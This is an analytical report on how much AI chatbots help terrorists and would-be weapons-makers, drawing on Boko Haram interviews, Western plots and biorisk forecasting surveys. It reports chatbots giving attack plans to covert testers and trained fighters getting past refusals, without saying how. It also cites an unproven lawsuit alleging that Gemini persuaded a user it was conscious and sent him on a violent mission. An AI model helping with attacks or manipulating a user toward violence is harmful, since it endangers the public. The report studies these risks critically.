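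A chatbot's help might matter even when the information is public. The people most likely to benefit are those who would never have spent weeks searching. Public information may also be of little use to someone who doesn't know which of several contradictory manuals to believe. And a chatbot's reply may be the first response a person gets to an idea they have told no one else. Emily Klein, also of Moonshot, told DW that a chatbot can validate grievances and encourage people in what they already believe, although she sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. On this view, a refusal can do some good even when the information is public, because it doesn't encourage the person to continue.

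Someone who uses a company's chatbot to plan an attack also leaves a record that staff might notice. Alexe points out that locally hosted models, by contrast, make the early stages of planning hard to observe. Strict refusals could push some people towards those models. That isn't a good reason to answer them, but it means a refusal is more useful if staff also look into the request that prompted it.

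The strongest reason to take failed refusals seriously is that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on safeguards to keep the public from getting help with biological or chemical weapons. Both companies treat their leading models as able to give significant help with known weapons of these kinds. Walsh argued that GAO's results show "these products are not fully in the control" of their makers, FedScoop reports. A failed safeguard may do little harm when the bomb-making information is already in old manuals, but the same failure would be much more serious if the model could provide information the manuals don't contain.

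A chatbot's failure on explosives doesn't predict a failure on pathogens if its maker guards biology more tightly than conventional weapons. This limits what GAO's tests can show. Tech Against Terrorism criticizes a similar priority in government reviews of new models, which it says concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as secondary. But the experts' transcripts suggest that biological safeguards have sometimes failed too, at least on older models.

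GAO could turn its exercise into a test of uplift fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign people instead of chatbots, with half using a chatbot and half a search engine for the same 12 hours. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Gupta and colleagues used a similar design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans. The test would still cover only plans, not weapons, but it would replace "weeks or months" with a measurement.

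Until somebody does this, the fact that plotters used a chatbot is poor evidence that they needed one. Dass expects many more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't think we can say that AI will cause many more attacks.

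## Reported use by armed groups and lone plotters

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, said that by 2024 both of its factions had teams assigned to question chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on terrorism and technology, published their accounts on 10 July 2026 in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Most other evidence on AI and weapons comes from volunteers, exam questions or investigators posing as attackers, whereas Juelich's interviewees had belonged to a group that was carrying out attacks. Their accounts are good evidence that an armed group took AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that AI made the group more dangerous.

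### Who talked to Juelich

The insurgency began in 2009, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the ISIS network. The other, its rival, is usually known as JAS.

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Some were therefore interviewed more than once and could add to or correct their accounts. Juelich found people willing to talk because she had worked on the group for almost a decade, but it still took "a lot of trust building", she said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

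The former fighters who came to trust the researcher included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security. They were not a random sample, but they were the right people to ask about the tools because the factions generally kept ordinary fighters from using the tools. However, specialists in a new technology tend to think well of it, and their accounts can't show how often the rest of the group acted on a chatbot's advice.

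Press reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. France 24 reports that the last ones took place in mid-2025. Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing the interview dates with the years the interviewees described. An AFP interview with Juelich, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, reports that the interviewees described AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one person could speak about 2025. ADF Magazine likewise reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024.

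Most of the AI use that the former members described took place before the models in Active Site's laboratory trial came out, and long before the models of late 2026, so the interviews can't show whether the group would get more or less help from AI today.

### What they said AI was for

The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the factions used chatbots at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, AI helped them identify captured military equipment, fix weapons that didn't work and improve explosive devices. During operations they asked it for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. ASIS International adds that some described using AI to improve armed drones.

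Much of this was ordinary problem-solving. One former member said the group asked a chatbot about anything it didn't fully understand, according to HSToday. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that AI worked as an "operational assistant". Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert whose own research suggests the same, told the newspaper that terrorist groups use AI more for practical support than for futuristic weapons programmes.

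The factions' AI teams had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International. Fighters sent questions to a commander or a team member, who consulted the chatbot and sent back an answer. The teams also managed paid subscriptions, with help from ISIS-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Foreign operatives trained ISWAP's commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. HSToday describes one session for some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. JAS members said that other jihadist contacts had trained them.

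A chatbot subscription costs very little, so the expensive parts of this arrangement were people, secure equipment and foreign trainers. The factions evidently thought using AI well was a skill worth teaching. Active Site's volunteers had only four hours of such training and worked alone, so their weak results may not show how well a team would do if it used chatbots for months and could consult experienced bomb-makers. The help the former members described went mostly to an organisation that already knew how to fight, which is closer to expert uplift than to novice uplift.

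They also said that refusals rarely stopped them. One former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training" could get past the restrictions. This agrees with covert tests in which investigators obtained attack plans from public chatbots. Better refusals would solve only part of the problem, because many of the group's questions were about repairs, logistics or vehicles, and a company could not refuse those without also refusing many legitimate users, such as mechanics. But Juelich told AFP that safeguards should have stopped the requests about explosives and "they haven't".

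ASIS International reports that AI companies told the New York Times their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. Juelich's study doesn't test that claim, but it does suggest a more demanding test than most companies describe, in which a trained team shares methods and keeps trying after a refusal.

### The motorcycle jumps

In the study's best-known story, trenches around Nigerian military bases had stopped ISWAP's attacks, so its commanders asked a chatbot how to make a motorcycle jump like one they had seen in a film. A former member told Juelich that after repeated practice, "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

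The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were all the trainees, about 69% died. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The group had AI's advice but still seems to have learned mostly by trial and error.

Some retellings leave out the deaths. In *The handler was the app*, Dexter Ingram writes that the riders "jumped until they stopped falling in" and then took the base. Ingram, who used to run the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, is careful about the study's limits elsewhere in the essay, so the omission is probably a storytelling choice. But anyone who reads only that version would think the advice had worked well.

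It isn't certain that the attack succeeded either. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, a later assault reportedly cleared the trenches. The database provisionally matches the episode to an attack on the town of Kukawa in November 2024, because a newspaper at the time described fighters on motorcycles crossing trenches there. The same article reported that the state governor had praised the army for Boko Haram's "decisive defeat". If the match is right, crossing the trenches did not win the battle. But the match may be wrong, and officials have their own reasons to announce victories, so it is unclear what the group gained from an effort that took 18 lives.

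It is also unclear what the chatbot added. The idea came from a film, and stunt riders had jumped over obstacles for decades before anyone could ask a chatbot about it. The riders then had to learn the skill, a form of tacit knowledge, by riding. The chatbot's answers may have made things worse if they persuaded commanders that the jump was safer than it was, but they may have saved lives if the commanders would otherwise have tried it with no advice.

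### How far to trust the accounts

An interviewee who left in 2024 and spoke in mid-2025 had to remember events from a year or two earlier. People usually remember whether they attended a training course with a projector and foreign instructors, but they are much less reliable about whether a particular answer came from a chatbot, a video or a colleague, or how large an explosion was before somebody changed the design.

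The group's procedure made the chatbot's contribution harder to judge. Questions went up the ranks and answers came back down, so a fighter who received good advice couldn't tell whether it came from the chatbot or from the experienced person who relayed it. Team members could have corrected a bad answer or added something of their own along the way. Only they could say whether this happened, provided they had paid attention at the time.

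Former fighters also have their own interests. HumAngle's *Seeking Redemption, Spurring Terror*, an investigation of Nigeria's state-backed deradicalisation scheme, examines whether deserters want redemption or are just trying to survive. HumAngle didn't investigate Juelich's interviewees, and nothing suggests that they lied to her. But a man who helped to make bombs may find it easier to say "AI told us" than to say that he worked it out himself. He might also exaggerate his access to secret technology to seem important, or play down what he knows because he fears prosecution. These motives could distort his account in different ways, and nobody knows which was strongest.

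Some features of the accounts make them more believable. Members of two rival factions described similar teams and training, although the training came from different contacts. Someone trying to impress a foreign researcher with the power of AI would also be unlikely to invent a story in which 18 of his comrades died following its advice.

Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to show. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. The interviews don't establish whether this effect is slight or very large. Ingram points out that Juelich's evidence is testimony, without server logs or forensic examination, and doesn't prove that the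 fighters became measurably more lethal.

### What the group could do before

Boko Haram had been fighting for well over a decade before it used chatbots, and it already had experienced bomb-makers, commanders who had learned from many battles, and internet access. Juelich acknowledges this, and told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, according to HSToday, or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

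In an unusually concrete example, one former fighter said his group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and that it learned from AI that sending 20 is sometimes better. At the same 30% loss rate, a group of 20 would lose six, so deaths would fall by 90% even if the advice did nothing to improve each fighter's chances. The more important question is whether the smaller attacks achieved as much, and the only evidence from the interviews is the former members' impression that they were better coordinated. A commander who had just lost 60 people would also have had reason to change tactics without advice from AI.

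The other reported gains have rival explanations too:

| Reported gain | What else might explain it | What might help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful bombs | Foreign trainers who came in the same years | Army and hospital records of blast injuries |
| Fewer fighters lost | Sending fewer fighters | Results of small and large attacks |
| Crossing trenches | A film and costly practice | Army accounts of the same assaults |
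| Using captured weapons | Trainers, manuals and online videos | How quickly fighters used such weapons before 2023 |

The foreign trainers' influence is the hardest to separate from that of AI. HSToday reports that they used the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge between jihadist groups, so they probably taught more than how to use chatbots. If records showed that ISWAP's bombs became deadlier after 2023, the trainers' own expertise could be the reason. Comparing ISWAP with an ISIS branch that had no AI training might help, but Juelich infers from the way ISIS usually shares skills that it has probably trained other branches too. If she is right, there may be no suitable branch to compare.

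Press accounts sometimes treat the use of AI as uplift. After listing what the groups did with chatbots, ASIS International writes that "all of this indicates an uplift" in their capabilities. It also quotes the report's statement that parallel improvements enabled coordinated drone attacks on several sites, which "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That statement compares several improvements with one, rather than a group that has AI with the same group without it, so it is consistent with the study's more modest claim.

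The most natural reading is still that AI provided a moderate benefit. Organisations don't usually keep paying people for work they find useless, and an experienced bomb-maker who can keep asking an AI questions should learn faster than one who can't. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the former members' description of a series of small gains in an existing campaign.

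### Eleven plots or twelve

Attacks in Europe and North America leave different evidence, such as seized phones and court papers. On 28 October 2026, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. They looked only at help with preparing an attack and left out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda.

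According to the article's introduction, ICCT has also identified "at least eleven" plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The two numbers are compatible, because "at least eleven" is a minimum and the sentence about the twelve gives no starting date. The twelfth might be an earlier case, or one that ICCT added after it first wrote "at least eleven", but a difference of one plot doesn't change any conclusion about AI.

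The selection of plots is a far bigger problem, because all twelve involved AI. The collection can illustrate what plotters ask a chatbot, but it can't show whether AI helps them do better, because it has no plots without AI to compare them with. Growth in such a list could also be misleading. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, 20 of them succeed, and AI makes no difference. If ten plotters use a chatbot one year and 50 do the next, the number of AI-assisted plots rises fivefold and the number of those that succeed rises from about two to about ten, even though the total number of successful attacks stays at 20.

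According to Small Wars Journal, an article by Broekaert and Webber found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Ordinary people were also using chatbots more by then, which could explain part of the increase. A plotter who asks a chatbot about everything else will probably ask it about the plot too.

Chatbots also leave better records than books do. Police may never learn that a plotter read a manual in a library, but questions he asked a chatbot may survive on his phone or in his account, dated and in his own words. Some of the rise in AI-assisted plots may therefore be a rise in plots where investigators can see what the plotter read. But police don't always publish what they find on a phone, and some plotters use models that run on their own computers, so the true number of AI-assisted plots could also be higher than the public one.

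Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is a larger collection with the same limits. Ingram reports that it contains more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" to terrorism or mass violence, and that these cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. That is a little over two deaths per case, about the average for terrorist attacks of all kinds in the past half-century. Both totals are minimums, and the cases that become public aren't typical, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But the figures provide no evidence that attackers with chatbots have been exceptionally deadly, and AI did not necessarily cause the deaths in these cases.

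ICCT is less cautious about the Boko Haram research, saying it shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". In the passage ADF Magazine quotes, Juelich wrote that users had circumvented "some safeguards". The difference matters to a company deciding whether its filters are worth improving.

### What individual cases show

On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, had shot himself moments earlier, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said within days that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

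Livelsberger died, so there was no trial and no court has examined what the chatbot contributed. Police had his questions, which are strong evidence that he used it. It is unclear whether the chatbot changed the outcome, in which nobody else died. He was a long-serving soldier who could have found public information by other means and may have known much of it already. The chatbot could have saved him time, but nothing made public shows that he would have failed without it.

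In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives, according to a federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with bomb-making material. Park died in custody in June, so these claims will probably never reach a jury.

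If the complaint is accurate, Bartkus had a human accomplice and a supply of material as well as a chatbot. He could not have built that particular bomb without the material, whatever he had read, while losing the chatbot might have delayed him or led him to a worse design. The complaint does not show how much each contributed, and prosecutors did not need to establish this because the charge against Park was about the material.

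The deadliest of these cases is from India. In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before an explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding comes from a watchdog, not a court, and establishes only that the research came before the explosion. The word "assistance" in the headline implies that ChatGPT's answers were useful. They may have been, but the cell members could also have already known what they looked up, been refused, or received advice they didn't follow.

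In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning an attack on a school for ideological reasons. ICCT quotes the police as alleging that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". That wording is very cautious, and the details were still secret when ICCT wrote in October. The case can be counted among plots with alleged AI use, but it can't yet support a claim about what AI contributed. Because police made the arrest before any attack, there is also no outcome that AI could have affected.

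Ingram describes a California lawsuit against Google in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the chatbot Gemini convinced his son that it was conscious and sent him on a violent mission. Gavalas went armed to a site near Miami airport in September 2025 and waited for a vehicle that never came. He died by suicide three days later. Google says that Gemini identified itself as an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The case was still open in July, and the allegations are unproven.

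Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas the intention to use a weapon, though nobody claims that it helped him build one. Few people have that intention, so a chatbot that could create it would be a serious problem even if it could not help with explosives. But one contested case, involving a man in the middle of a divorce, is very little evidence of how often this happens. Trials and written tests that measure technical help would not detect a chatbot's effect on intention.

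### What AI companies disclose

AI companies could answer some of the questions that interviews and police statements leave open, because they may still have the conversations. They could check whether a chatbot refused, whether its answer was correct, and whether the user later said the advice had failed. So far they have published little of this information for cases involving weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse, but those from 2025 dealt mostly with hacking, fraud and influence campaigns.

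After the Boko Haram study came out, OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships to find and disrupt dangerous activity. In the newspaper's report, neither company said how many accounts it had closed for weapons-related use or whether it had found the accounts that Juelich's interviewees described.

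The number of bans alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company bans 40 accounts in a year for questions about explosives. Twenty belong to curious teenagers with one account each, and the other 20 belong to a single armed group that opens a new account after every ban. The total would not show that the company had stopped 20 harmless people and inconvenienced one dangerous group. If the number rose to 80 the next year, that could mean twice as much misuse or a better filter.

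More useful figures would include how many people the company thinks were behind the accounts, what the chatbot had told them before the company intervened, and how often the company told the police. Publishing these figures might teach attackers what the company can detect, so Hersman has proposed a centre where company representatives and officials with security clearance could combine their information in private. This would help because companies see users' questions but don't know who has a workshop, while police who find a workshop may not know what a chatbot said. The public would still have to trust the centre's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

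Even complete records from one company would miss a group that uses several chatbots, as Boko Haram's teams did. Juelich made a similar point about safeguards, telling the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

### No confirmed chemical or biological weapon

There is no confirmed case of anyone making a working chemical or biological weapon with AI's help. The attacks and plots described here involved either conventional weapons or no weapon made with AI's help. ADF Magazine reports that neither Boko Haram faction has been able to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

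Some former members said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and others expressed openness to them. Being open to such weapons is much less than having a programme to build them. According to The Decoder, Juelich wrote that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" but called this a warning to take the risk seriously. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that groups with close ties to local people have a reason to hold back, because they could lose recruits, supplies and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately. That restraint would be weaker in a group that had already turned on local people.

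The absence of a confirmed case provides limited reassurance because chemical and biological attacks are rare. Historically, the two together made up roughly one terrorist attack in 500. At that rate, a collection of 30 AI-assisted cases would contain about 0.06 of them on average. If AI had made such attacks ten times as common, the expected number would still be only 0.6, and the chance of finding none would be better than even (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). A few dozen cases are therefore enough to show that plotters use chatbots, but far too few to detect even a large change in the rarest kinds of attack.

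## Forecasts and the disagreement over who is helped most

Records of real plots can't show whether AI is making chemical and biological attacks more common, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. Nobody can check most of these estimates within a useful time, but in one survey the experts also predicted how well Active Site's volunteers would do in the laboratory, and those results were only months away.

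### Predicting the laboratory trial

The survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict uncertain events. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe surveying 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Before the results were in, each predicted what share of the volunteers would complete all three core tasks.

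| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Overall, forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no significant difference.

Chance could explain some of the error. The internet group had only 76 people, so its result is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 15%, and 12% may have been a good forecast. For the AI group the range is about 1% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above it.

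The virologists made the largest errors, but they expected the smallest relative increase from AI. Their median forecasts imply an increase of a third, compared with a doubling for the superforecasters. The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than chatbots, perhaps because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the basics were. The sample is too small to be sure that superforecasters are better at this kind of forecast, and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

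The same people also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some may have shifted towards the others' answers.

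They didn't expect much from a repeat of the trial either. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

### The study of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had published a broader study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in July 2025. In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

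| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

In the last row, governments require leading models to stay closed and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders, while developers protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The experts thought these measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, about nine-tenths.

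That number is encouraging, but it applies under stricter rules than those of 2026. Capable open-weight models are easy to get. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on one download site in May. Most are presumably too weak to matter here, but no company's filters apply to a group that uses a strong one. Order screening would still apply to that group, so some of the estimated benefit might remain.

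Two of the other figures are hard to reconcile. The median expert estimated a slightly lower risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus than if AI scored highly on a written test, even though the first scenario would greatly increase the number of people who could start an epidemic. The quarter-point gap may be noise, but even equal figures would be surprising. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, and raised their estimates for everything else such an AI might do.

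The forecasters were also wrong about when AI would match the best virologists on a written test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but when the institute ran the comparison with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. They underestimated how well AI would do on the test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as assuming that experts always underestimate the risk, would have fixed both errors.

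### What conditional forecasts can bear

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster can answer that without thinking the Democrats will win.

Conditional and unconditional forecasts have to fit together. Call the epidemic A and the high test score B. Then

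P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

Someone who puts P(A) at 0.3% and P(A if B) at 1.5% can't give B more than a 20% chance, because 1.5% times the chance of B can't exceed 0.3%. Each person's answers should obey this limit, though a group's medians needn't obey it exactly. A low chance of B makes sense for experts who expected AI to reach the test score after 2030. Once they learned that AI had already reached it, they should have raised their estimate of A from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless they had changed their minds about what the score meant.

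The later survey suggests that other forecasters didn't think the score raised the risk that much. The 77 people who predicted the results of the Active Site trial gave their 0.3% estimate months after o3 had matched the virologists, and their estimate covered a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two panels were not identical, and some members of the second may not have known about o3. Still, a reader who takes 1.5% as the current risk because AI has met the condition is relying on a number that a similar panel did not endorse.

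It would take a very long time to find out who was right. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be almost as likely under a 1.5% risk as under a 0.3% risk. Even at a constant 1.5% a year, it would take about 200 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Forecasters with excellent records earned them on events that happen often enough to score, and they may be able to tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance but not 0.3% from 0.4%. In the later survey, the middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

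The meaning of a forecast also depends on how the question is worded. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether such an attack occurred depends on whether one counts the chlorine that Iraqi insurgents added to truck bombs. Similarly, Parry and colleagues included laboratory accidents in "human-caused" outbreaks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories, and that accidents may increase as a result. A forecast of human-caused outbreaks could therefore rise even if nobody were closer to making a weapon.

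These estimates can still support decisions that don't depend on the exact number. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000), which would justify substantial effort on safeguards. If the true increase were a tenth of that, cheap measures such as checking orders might still be worthwhile, but a ban on open-weight models would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

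The nearest thing to a 2026 update is AIRO, a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week, including human-caused epidemics. The headline forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published in September, are for a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median forecast from four models was a 6% chance by the end of 2050, compared with 2% from human experts who answered a similar question in May and June. Neither figure can replace the 0.3% or the 1.5%, because this event is about 8,000 times as deadly. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities they have not yet demonstrated.

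### Novices, because there are so many of them

Forecasts of the total risk do not show whom AI would help most. People who worry mainly about novices argue that a small improvement in the abilities of a very large group can produce more capable people than a large improvement in a small group.

Righetti describes a scenario, not a claim about current models, in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning an attack. In this scenario, the number of people worldwide who could engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates of that chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

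The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the newcomers are less inclined to try. Before AI, a capable biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a capable science graduate, and 30 times as likely as anyone else who is capable. Even so, newcomers make most of the attempts after AI. Multiplying his rounded figures for the size of each group, the share who could make a virus and the share of those who would try gives doctorate holders about half of attempts before AI and about a tenth afterwards. Their attempts double, while everyone else's rise more than twentyfold.

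The forecasters in the Active Site survey seem to have reasoned in a similar way. If a new trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If one part of the risk, *n*, grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest, *f*, doesn't depend on it, then *f* + *n* = 0.3 and *f* + 5*n* = 0.7, so *n* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.2. On this reading, they attributed about a third of the existing risk to novices, but would attribute more than two-thirds to them if novices' success rose fivefold. The same split predicts a risk of 1.2% if half the novices succeeded, and their actual median was 1.3%.

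All this depends on an uplift that nobody has yet observed in a laboratory. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates. Active Site's volunteers showed no significant gain, and the forecasters' 11% for 2030 is less than five points above the internet group's 2025 result. Studies of planning also disagree. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* contrasts a 2024 study, which found no significant improvement in people's plans for biological attacks, with a December 2025 RAND paper, which concluded that current models do increase the risk. It notes that the two used different methods and measured different outcomes.

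A larger trial with current models could count heavily against the novice position if several hundred beginners had months to work and good training in using AI, and the AI group still gained only two or three percentage points. A gain that small, multiplied across 20 million science graduates, would not be negligible, but it would be far from Righetti's scenario.

### Experts, because they benefit first

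The rival view is that the danger starts with trained people. They know what to ask, they can spot a wrong answer, and many are held back by one or two specific gaps that an AI could fill. People who hold this view cite Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters as precedents. They argue that a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial before tightening its safeguards will act too late, because people with partial training may already have had useful help for years.

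A little direct evidence supports this. In an OpenAI experiment published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, the task was entirely written, and the model is now very old.

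Experts have less room to improve, which weakens the view that AI helps them most. Righetti gives doctorate holders in laboratory biology a 20% chance of being able to make a virus without AI, and in his scenario AI only doubles that chance. Experts might well benefit first but still add less to the total risk than non-experts.

Supporters can answer that total harm depends on what people make as well as how many can make it. Righetti's model covers individuals and very small groups, not governments or organisations like Aum. When he adds AI that helps discover new viruses, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. AI companies' higher thresholds concern this kind of danger, for which a specialist's judgement would probably matter most.

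Researchers could test the expert position by giving trained biologists two laboratory tasks outside their specialty and letting each person use AI for one, chosen at random. If the biologists did no better with AI, that position would be much weaker. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Righetti, writing for METR, says that expert studies will be much harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define, but he wants researchers to start piloting them now.

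### Ordinary attacks, better planned

Both of those positions are about biology. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in Breaking Defense in September 2026 that this focus is a mistake, because AI companies are so worried about a remote danger that they overlook a more immediate one. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and Brobst thinks AI's most likely effect is to make such attacks more competent.

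He wants the companies to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, treat these weapons as seriously as chemical and biological ones, and work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts. He also wants stricter safeguards on requests to translate weapons manuals, because a group that captures foreign equipment may not be able to read the instructions.

Brobst could be right about the most likely harm even if biological weapons account for more of the expected harm. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year, an invented round number, and AI makes it 10% deadlier. That is 800 more deaths nearly every year. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 there would be no epidemic and no deaths. His 90% range for the total with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. The 800 extra deaths from conventional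 attacks are similar in scale to the bottom of that range but tiny compared with the top.

Brobst's evidence is weaker than his logic. He attributes the difference between the 2015 San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, and the Paris attacks that year, which killed 130, largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Paris attackers were three coordinated teams backed by an ISIS network. A chatbot could have helped the couple plan, but it couldn't have given them more attackers.

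Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, make the broader objection. They argue that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience and carelessness, which AI can't remove, and that large attacks also need trust, money and coordination. They therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no great rise in sophisticated attacks. They add that a modest increase still matters when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, so they disagree with Brobst mainly about the size of the effect. Broekaert and Clarke similarly reject predictions of pandemonium, but they think anything that makes an attack easier to prepare is especially useful to decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and ISIS and to the people they inspire.

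Police files could settle more of this disagreement than another test of chatbots. Investigators could compare similar plots with and without AI over several years. If the plotters who used AI failed just as often and killed no more people, Brobst's position would be much weaker. The comparison would have to include foiled and abandoned plots, because a list of completed attacks leaves out most of the incompetent plotters, whom AI is supposed to help.

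### Intent and organisation as the real limits

Byman and Subrahmanian also doubt that a lack of knowledge is what holds most terrorists back. A failed experiment can embarrass a group, use up scarce money and expose its members to the police, so groups prefer methods that already work. Cronin's theory that violent groups adopt cheap, proven technologies is consistent with this. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that the threats people anticipate from AI are often shaped more by worst-case speculation than by demonstrated use.

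On this view, even perfect instructions for a biological weapon would interest few groups, because most have supporters they don't want to infect. Knowledge is also little help to an organisation that is short of money, splits into factions or can't keep a secret.

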